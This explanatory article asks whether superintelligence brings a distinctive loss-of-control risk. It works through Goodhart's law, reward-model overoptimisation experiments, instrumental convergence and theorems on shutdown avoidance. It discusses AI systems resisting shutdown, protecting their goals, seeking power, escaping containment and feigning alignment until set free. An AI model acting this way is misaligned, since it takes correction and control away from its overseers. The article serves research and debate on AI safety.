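# Uncontainable optimisation: does superintelligence bring a risk that human-level AI does not?

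## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the argument in outline

Uncontainable optimisation is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than people would pursue its targets so effectively that no available barrier would reliably hold it while people were using it. Under this claim, a system about as capable as a person would not pose this danger. The term is not standard, and writers on AI risk discuss the claim under other names, such as loss of control or the control problem, usually as part of a larger argument about what a far more capable system would do to the world.

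Optimisation here means searching possible actions or outcomes for those that score highest on some target. Route-planning software does this when it looks for the shortest delivery round. A search is stronger when a smaller fraction of the possibilities score as well as the one it finds. Among a million possible routes, for example, a planner that finds one of the ten best optimises more strongly than a planner that finds one of the thousand best. By this definition, software can optimise without wanting anything or being conscious.

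Either half of the claim could be wrong without the other. People may be able to contain a superintelligence, and the danger would then be smaller than claimed. It may also be that weaker systems already pose the danger, in which case a plan to build human-level AI first and take the serious precautions later would start them too late.

### Two levels of ability

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The word "general" excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else. Authors differ on how capable a general system has to be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study mostly from Google DeepMind, sets the bar at the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires a system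 that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The second standard is much higher, because nobody matches the best chemist, the best tax lawyer and the best programmer at once. Genewein and colleagues would count a system at expert level across the board as a form of superintelligence, above their AGI. The median person is the more useful starting point for the claim, which is about what changes between a typical person's level and something far beyond it.

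The best-known definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters to people. The definition does not specify how much "greatly" is, or whether the comparison is with one gifted person or with an institution. The second question matters because people do most difficult things in groups. A system could outdo every individual physicist and still achieve less than a large physics laboratory.

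Genewein and colleagues close that gap by comparing the system with groups. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts over ten years put in 200,000 years of work, which the system would have to beat in about one year. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and so raise the level of human performance the system has to beat. Without a fixed date, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

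The stricter definition makes alarming claims about superintelligence easier to believe. A system that beats 20,000 experts at whatever they spend a decade on would probably also beat a company's security team. But the same definition leaves a wide range between AGI and superintelligence, and saying that AGI is safe and superintelligence is not does not show where in that range the danger begins. Genewein and colleagues treat the whole range as a continuum. They use the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight, and they do not need an exact threshold on it for either AGI or superintelligence.

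### What separates them

Part of the answer has little to do with how intelligent an AI is. An AI is a program whose code people have, so it can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Genewein and colleagues derive a list of advantages over biological minds from this fact.

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Current language models can process several books in seconds, and more computing power lets a system think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by a research organisation that expects superintelligence to end in disaster, says that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. That figure compares components and is not a ratio of thinking speeds, because a model needs an enormous number of switching operations for each word it produces.

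Memory is another advantage, since digital working memory can be vastly larger than a person's and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet. Copying may matter more than either. A person takes decades to train and cannot be in two places, whereas an operator can duplicate an AI together with everything it has learned, pause the copies, restore them from a backup or move them to other computers. If one copy learns something, the others can replay the record of how it did so, and copies of the same model can even share the numerical adjustments that learning produces.

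An AGI would have all of these advantages from its first day, without being superintelligent, and they grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute rises roughly tenfold a year, combining better chips (about 1.5 times a year), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Ten more years at that rate would provide enough compute to run ten billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. Spending may well not keep growing that fast. On the study's more cautious figures, which leave out growth in spending, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload still falls fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade.

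The phrase "human-level AI" is ambiguous about the number of copies. One copy running at about the speed of a person is roughly comparable to a capable employee, and organisations have long experience of supervising employees. The comparison fails for a million copies that work day and night and share everything they learn, even if no single copy is brighter than the median person. Genewein and colleagues list such collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and AI that improves AI. They leave open which kinds of task a bigger group would help with. Some problems are hard to divide, and a large group of median chess players would not play as well as a grandmaster.

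The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further, concluding from much the same facts that AI will not stay near the human level for long. Its main example is Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is a favourable case because it has fixed rules, an exact score and unlimited practice against oneself. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that shortages of training data, the rising difficulty of research and the time experiments take could all slow progress, and they decline to predict by how much. Superintelligence would also remain subject to the limits of physics and computation. But the argument about containment does not depend on the timetable, because it concerns what a superintelligence would do if people built one.

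### An uneven profile in 2026

Both definitions treat ability as if it rose evenly, but by the end of 2026 it had not. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within about a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

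*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared four days after the release, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The test is harsher than it looks because it uses only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It is therefore a better measure of how bad the models' weak spots are than of how often an ordinary user would hit one.

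Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". It blurs the line between human-level AI and superintelligence, because a system can be far better than the median person at number theory and still count mugs less reliably than most people. If a system counts as AGI only once the weakest of its important skills reaches the human median, its best skills will by then be far above that median. Genewein and colleagues accept this and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further and advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI at all.

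Containment depends on which skills advance first. An AI could surpass humans at finding software flaws or winning over a guard years before it can see as reliably as they do. Such a system might be hard to contain even though it does not meet the definition of AGI. But unreliability also gives people some protection. A plan of twenty steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of success and no second attempts, works only about 54 per cent of the time. Real systems can often check their work and retry, so the protection is weaker than in this example, and it shrinks as reliability improves.

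### Six premises

The two broad ways to stay safe from a powerful optimiser are alignment, which means making it pursue what people want, and containment, which means limiting what it can affect, whatever it pursues. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, makes a similar distinction between the alignment problem of whether a system's goals stay consistent with human values and the control problem of whether people could contain the system or switch it off.

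The argument for uncontainable optimisation says that alignment may fail and that containment would then fail too. It has six premises:

1. A superintelligence would optimise very strongly.
2. Strong optimisation of a flawed target does great harm.
3. An optimiser tends to work against the limits that people place on it.
4. No practical container would hold a system far more capable than its keepers.
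5. People could not correct the failure afterwards.
6. Premises 1 to 5 do not all hold of human-level AI.

The harm comes from the first two premises. A target that people can write down or measure is usually a stand-in for what they want, and the two tend to diverge when the target is optimised hard (Goodhart's law). But premise 2 applies only if the target is flawed, so someone who expected alignment to go well could accept all six premises and still expect no disaster. A defender of the argument must therefore also assume that the first superintelligences will have flawed targets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asserts this separately in its own case, calling wrong goals "very likely".

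Premises 3 and 4 remove the protection. Premise 3 rests on the idea that very different final goals favour the same means, such as resources and continued operation, so restricting either gets in the way of almost any goal. If this were false, modest containment might be enough, because the system would not be working against it. Premise 4 is about the gap in capability between a superintelligence and the people guarding it, so it depends on what tools those people have. It could be true if they have only ordinary computers and false if they have other advanced AI systems.

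Premise 5 separates a bad accident from a permanent one. Engineers have made aircraft and reactors safer largely by studying the ones that failed. That method works only if people can still fix things after a failure, and the fear is that they could not do so after losing control of a superintelligence.

Premise 6, which is easy to overlook, makes the comparison with human-level AI. Premises 2 and 3 are about optimisers in general, although the word "superintelligence" in the first premise affects how all the others are read. If these two premises are true, they are presumably true to some degree of an AGI and of today's models as well. Anyone who claims that human-level AI is free of the danger has to show which of the first five premises fails for it, and why.

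People who worry about superintelligence do not all rely on every step of the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that broke opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains from 12 speakers in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals acquires resources, protects itself and displaces humanity. Another six chains, from four speakers, left out the goals and argued that people cannot control a vastly more intelligent entity because it can predict and exploit less intelligent beings. This shorter version rests almost entirely on premise 4. It requires fewer claims about optimisation, but does not explain why the system would exploit anyone.

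### What "distinctive" could mean

The claim that superintelligence brings a distinctive risk has at least three readings, and evidence that counts against one of them can support another.

The claim that superintelligence brings a risk that human-level AI does not could mean that the risk is new in kind, arising from a mechanism that operates in superintelligent systems but in nothing weaker. This is the boldest reading and the easiest to refute, since one clear case of the same mechanism in a weaker system would refute it. The claim could instead mean that the risk is the same but greater in degree. On that reading, ordinary AI already pursues bad targets too far and evades restrictions, and superintelligence would do so more often, more skilfully and with more harmful results. There would then be no capability threshold to watch for, and precautions ought to increase with capability.

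Or it could mean a threshold at which known risks combine. A dishonest accountant, for example, pursues a bad target with some skill, hides the evidence and may do lasting damage to a firm. But auditors, colleagues and courts usually stop the fraud before it brings down anything larger, so premises 2 and 3 hold of the accountant while 4 and 5 mostly do not. If they faced something they could not contain, every element would still be familiar, but the outcome would be different in kind. Premise 6 fits this reading best, because it denies only that the first five premises hold *together* of human-level AI.

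Writers do not always make clear which reading they intend. Rendall and colleagues call loss of control a "new" danger compared with those of earlier arms races between states, which were that a rival would pull ahead or that war would break out. The word "new" sounds like the first reading, but loss of control can be new in this sense and still be present, in a mild form, in the AI of 2026.

The threshold reading is also hard to test. Experiments on existing models can show whether a mechanism already operates and whether it strengthens as models improve. But nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, so arguments about what happens once an AI far outclasses the people trying to contain it have to rely on theory, analogy and trends that may not continue.

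### Defenders and critics

Bostrom's book brought the case for the danger to a wide audience. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds the starkest version, expecting human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Rendall and colleagues draw on international relations to argue that a race between the United States and China makes loss of control more likely, because it rewards cutting corners on safety.

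The best-known critics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to treating AI as something like a separate species and compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. They split "intelligence" into capability and power, and predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and treat alignment as one defence among many. The computer scientist Yann LeCun instead disputes premise 3, arguing that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves.

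*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes another camp, which fits neither side. Supporters of this "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence to be strong enough to overwhelm any rival state, and they also expect its operators to stay in charge of it. In effect, they accept premise 1 in full and reject premise 4, at least for the operators.

Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the defenders is about whether greater capability automatically brings greater power. As the blogger dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system is, or inevitably becomes, a more powerful one, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They think a system gets power when institutions give it access, money and authority, and that institutions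 can refuse. The defenders reply that a sufficiently capable system would not need to be given these things.

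## What happens when a flawed target is optimised hard

The argument starts from two claims: a superintelligence would optimise very strongly, and strong optimisation of a flawed target does great harm. Some writers treat the harm as close to automatic. Ruthenis (2022), in *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, compares a superintelligence to a planet-destroying beam that engineers must fire out of a cavern through a narrow tunnel, and holds that "the slightest failure to aim it properly" would kill everyone. Ruthenis grants that the analogy proves nothing by itself. Mathematically, however, strong optimisation of a flawed target can help, achieve nothing or do damage, depending on the flaw.

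### Measuring the strength of a search

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on how strongly something optimises. It takes the fraction of possible outcomes that score at least as well as the one reached, which is the chance that a blind draw would do equally well, and puts it on a logarithmic scale:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

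A planner that finds the best of 1,000 options applies about 10 bits of optimisation, and one that finds the best of a million applies about 20.

Every extra bit on this scale doubles the number of random draws needed, so reaching 100 bits by blind trial and error would take about 10³⁰ draws. Yet people reach very rare outcomes all the time. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which nobody would get from a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book. A playwright writes one by understanding plays, without ever considering most of the alternatives. The case for premise 1 is that a far more capable planner would do the same in every field, and so reach outcomes that people would never have found.

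The measure has awkward features, several of which readers raised in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. It does not separate intelligence from opportunity. A fool who learns the password to a huge forgotten bank account gains more optimisation power than Einstein, and a brilliant program on an isolated computer has none.

Measuring optimisation in bits also ignores side effects. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin does not come up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. It has exerted slightly less than one bit of optimisation, because an ordinary toss would have met the goal slightly more than half the time. Hitting a target can therefore take very little optimisation by this measure and still have enormous effects on everything else.

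### Ordinary errors and extreme ones

Suppose a company cannot observe a plan's true value V, only a score U = V + X, where X is the error. V and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A system generates many plans and picks the one with the highest score.

The score U then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, and the chosen plan has an expected true value of about 2.3. With a million plans, the winning score rises to about 6.9 on average and the expected true value to about 3.4.

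The winning plan is worth only half its score. More search still finds better plans, although searching a thousand times as many added only 1.1 to the winner's true value. Goodhart's law, which began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In this example the winner's score is higher than its true value, but the measure is still usable as a target.

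The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose X follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, while V stays normal. Near the middle, the distribution of X looks much like a bell curve, but the chance of an error above a large x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x³.

| Plans searched | Optimisation power | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
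|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 3.4 | 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a little selection for high scores helps, but a lot of it achieves almost nothing. About one plan in 10²³ has a true value above 10, whereas about one in a thousand has an error above 10. A plan's score of 10 is therefore almost certainly due to error, and its true value is not much better than that of a plan picked at random. The highest-scoring plan in a million has an average score of about 140, nearly all of it error.

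Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If value and error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected value back to its ordinary average. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. The outcome therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how hard the system searches.

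Assuming that errors are independent of true value is a strong assumption, and the outcome can be worse without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre plans have errors in their scores. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but hard selection still favours mediocre plans because only they reach extreme scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when overoptimisation is merely useless and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a strong case in which the errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest where the true value is lowest. Optimising the score then drives the true value to its minimum.

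A return to the average leaves the company with what it would have got by choosing at random, and how bad that is depends on the options. If they are all sensible business plans, the company wastes some effort. But a random arrangement of the matter in a city would kill everyone in it, so a system able to rearrange matter on that scale could do great harm even if its target were merely unrelated to what people want.

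### Targets that leave things out

A target can also be flawed because it omits something, even if everything it includes is measured correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a limit on how much of them is possible at once. In its example, the designers of a recommender system for online content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. These compete for users' attention, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

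An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers can measure only revenue and quality, a system that maximises their sum will raise both to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero. Its score rises from 10 to about 14, but the total people care about falls from 20 to about 14.

The loss stops there because the limit is on squares. Pushing variety or well-being below zero would use up the allowance again and leave less for the measured pair. In the general model, lowering one attribute always allows more of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed target that omits a valued attribute will then eventually push overall utility below any given level, if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute brings less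 benefit or requires giving up more of the others. The second is that some omitted attribute can get bad enough. The system only has to keep optimising for long enough; the proof does not depend on how it searches or whether it is superintelligent.

The model is harsh in assuming a fixed limit on resources, which means nobody can invent a way to have more of everything. A real optimiser might raise revenue by improving the technology, which could also benefit the community. The result is most worrying where the easy improvements have run out, or where taking resources from other uses takes less effort than inventing something.

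Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine the role of capability in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study targets that score outcomes, such as a cure for cancer, rather than the actions that lead to them. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy that scores best on a target that only approximates what the designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that acted at random while working on an electricity grid would be unlikely to get even one change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

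That is probably the closest thing to a formal version of the claim that superintelligence brings a danger weaker systems do not. Marklund and colleagues also prove that capping the agent's capability at the right level avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results. But their most capable agent is an idealisation that always finds the best policy, which no physical system could do in a world this complicated. The theorem does not show how close a real system can come to that ideal before the danger begins.

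*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, tries to define "catastrophic". A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than if they had not switched it on, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. The paper therefore compares the result with two reference points: how things would go if nobody deployed the agent, and how good a world would be if its state had nothing to do with human preferences. The closer the result is to the second, the more the agent has undone of what people have built up.

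### What experiments have measured

The experiments involve much smaller losses. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for their judgement, and it makes mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a chatbot exploits a reward model's mistakes. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them, and its score counted as the true or "gold" reward. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers to score well with one of the small models, either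 by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, or by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The gold reward rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the score from the small model went on climbing. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of 1,000 answers, the KL divergence is about 5.9. In the best-of-n formula, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then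 used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held.

Larger reward models postponed the decline. The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its answers started out better. But both peaked at almost the same distance and showed almost the same gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward. This suggests that a stronger system does not automatically overoptimise more, though the evidence is thin because it comes from two models that are tiny by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for systems that are.

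Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that are not independent of quality, with the answers that a reward model overrates most tending to be bad ones. Heavy tails are probably not the cause, because the two openly available reward models they tested had scores broadly consistent with light tails. If the errors had also been independent of quality, more optimisation should have kept helping. Length is a plausible example of how errors can depend on quality. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation will keep lengthening answers well past the point where it helps.

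Training a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias examined how much additional human feedback would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. This maximum grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm and 57 per cent for a straight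 line. The exact form is therefore not settled, but growth is very slow under either logarithmic formula.

Their theory also implies that the amount of optimisation the data can support, measured by KL divergence, grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, this means that 300,000 comparisons would support about 18 bits of optimisation, and 100 bits would need about 10³⁰ comparisons. This extrapolation is too pessimistic if reward models generalise well, because the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. Even so, the theory suggests that the quality of the target could fall behind if optimisation power grew much faster than human feedback.

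True quality often rises and then falls, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also improve throughout, decline at once, or decline and then recover. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The same paper describes a case from Wahi (2026) in which a changed prompt raised a model's score for the quality of its reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by getting it to mimic the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

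So the mechanism in premise 2 clearly operates in systems far below human level, but in these experiments it produced worse answers and nothing like a catastrophe. A superintelligence might search much more effectively over a much larger range of outcomes, including ones where the damage is physical and hard to undo.

### Searching less hard

An obvious remedy is to optimise less. In the heavy-tailed example, choosing the best of ten plans captures most of the available benefit. But it is hard for the company to tell when to stop, because it sees only the score, which keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could find the peak in the laboratory because they could compare the score with the gold reward. Outside the laboratory, people would have to judge the results themselves, and they may be unable to judge the plans of a system far more capable than they are.

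A designer could instead tell the system to accept any plan that is good enough. Kwa and colleagues treat this as choosing at random among the plans above some threshold. A modest threshold is fairly safe, but a very high one has the same heavy-tail problem as picking the maximum. The wording of the goal also matters. The AI with the coin had an easy goal and did all its damage by making more and more certain that it had met it.

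Another method, quantilisation, draws a plan at random from the best-scoring tenth of the plans that a person might have produced. This guarantees that no disaster is more than ten times as likely as it would be if the person had acted instead. But it limits the system to about 3.3 bits of optimisation beyond ordinary human behaviour. The sort of selection that would make a superintelligence worth having is more like picking from the best billionth of plans. The guarantee is then useless, because it allows a disaster to be up to a billion times as likely.

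Chatbot developers do something similar when they penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, usually as measured by KL divergence. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. If errors follow the t-distribution described earlier, a model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produce an answer with an error above 10,000. Its average score would be above 10, although its answers would be no better than before. Its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the divergence from choosing the better of two answers. Present reward models do not seem to have heavy-tailed scores, but other sources of reward might. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails.

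Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is to have the system leave every attribute outside its target unchanged, so that a gain on the target is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those attributes. The second is for people to keep revising the target. The researchers prove that this brings steady improvement if each target covers what matters most at the time, the system does not waste resources, and the world does not change much between revisions.

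Superintelligence would make that last condition the hardest to meet, because a very fast system might do a great deal before anyone revised the target. Even in a small experiment, the benefit of a revision can be short-lived. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy that learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores. Each update corrected the proxy, but each time training overoptimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback resisted overoptimisation much better, so the quality of feedback matters as well as its frequency. With either kind of feedback, people must remain able to change the target, and a system with reasons to protect its current goals might try to stop them.

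### Whether AI systems are optimisers

The theorems assume a system that pursues one target consistently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that advanced AI has to do this. No physical system could do enough computation to always choose whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes, so every real agent, including people, falls short of that standard. Grace thinks many useful systems could fall far short. A vast collection of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y" might keep a house tidy without looking for new and strange ways to do so. An AI that worked to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast as a good manager does, and never think of manipulating everyone's brains. Customers may prefer such systems, because a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would be a bad product.

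One reply is that overoptimisation does not need a unified agent. In best-of-n, the language model only writes answers, and simple code picks the one with the highest score. Neither part has plans or wants anything, but together they overoptimise. A training process can do the same, and so can a company that keeps whichever version of its product scores best.

This reply works better for small harms than for large ones. Blind selection can produce bad answers, but the catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe come from an agent that plans its actions across a whole environment. If Grace is right about what people will build, premise 1 could fail for many highly capable systems. But Grace also expects companies to build somewhat more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because part of the harm falls on people who are not their customers. By 2026 companies were also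 selling agents that work towards a goal for long periods, and Aouad and colleagues expect such agents to make overoptimisation worse.

Grace also doubts that a slightly wrong target is so dangerous. Some argue that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet image generators trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose. An AI that learned human values from many examples might reproduce them about as accurately.

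An image generator produces typical faces, whereas a strong optimiser looks for extreme cases. Searching for the image that a face-recognition network rates as most face-like can produce a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. The network's small errors hardly matter for ordinary photographs, but they matter a great deal in this search because it favours images that the network overrates. How closely a learned target must match the intended one therefore depends on how hard the system will optimise it, and nobody knows how close the match would need to be for a superintelligence.

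A more capable system would very likely understand better what people meant, and would know that the designers of the recommender system also cared about the community. But a system can understand what its designers want without having it as a target. The experiments of Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small scale: a larger reward model, which judges the answers, made overoptimisation milder, whereas a larger language model, which writes them, made almost no difference.

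So the objection succeeds if developers can make the system's own understanding of people part of its target. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues does not rule that out, because it covers only fixed targets. The remaining worry, which Grace also raises, is that training might produce a system that has some other goal but understands what its makers want and acts accordingly until they set it free. A better understanding of people would make such a system's pretence more convincing.

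## Why an optimiser might work against the limits placed on it

A system with a flawed target is less dangerous if people can stop it, correct it or keep it away from anything it could damage. Premise 3 is that an optimiser tends to work against such limits, because they interfere with nearly any goal. If so, the limits have to withstand deliberate attempts to get past them, which is much harder than preventing accidents.

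### Means that serve most goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully, because almost any advanced goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, keep its goals from being changed, protect itself from damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

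Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might have no final goal except calculating digits of pi. It would calculate more digits if it kept running, kept that goal, and had more computers, better reasoning and better technology. A barrier that confined it to one machine would reduce the number of digits it could calculate, and would likewise hinder a system whose goal was to make paperclips or cure cancer.

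This argument does not depend on machines having a built-in desire to preserve themselves, so LeCun's objection that they would have none does not refute it. Bostrom agrees that they need not have one. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with most other things they want.

Modest goals do not clearly avoid the problem either. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps gathering resources to check the count again and again, much like the AI that vaporised a coin and kept monitoring the result. The agent has no reason to stop if the extra checks have no downside and it has nothing better to do.

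Bostrom also lists exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that trading partners could trust it. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks advanced technology or competes with others of similar strength. The last exception would often apply to a human-level AI, whose competitors would include people.

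### A theorem about shutdown

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or choose one of three other end states and stay there. The rewards for all four end states, including shutdown, are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, it would do so 999 times in 1,000. The best policy usually avoids shutdown, even though the agent has no built-in wish to survive, because one of the many alternatives is likely to have a higher reward.

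Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown gives the agent 0.5 on average, and a choice among A, B and C gives it 0.75.

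The theorem is about rearrangements of rewards, so it does not assume that rewards are drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and only six of these put the highest reward on shutdown. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in a position where moving left means immediate death and the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. For most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy does not go left, even though few of those assignments resemble the game's real scoring.

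The result depends on several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it never makes a mistake.
- It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.
- It can never leave the shutdown state, and it could reach other end states instead.

The long horizon matters because an agent that cared only about its next step would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the state in which it makes its choice, and each would be higher half the time. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, which are rarely optimal, but they have not proved this. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

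### If nobody knows the goal

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random desires, and finds that this supports much weaker conclusions than Bostrom drew. In a single decision between two acts, such as using a power station or leaving it alone, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

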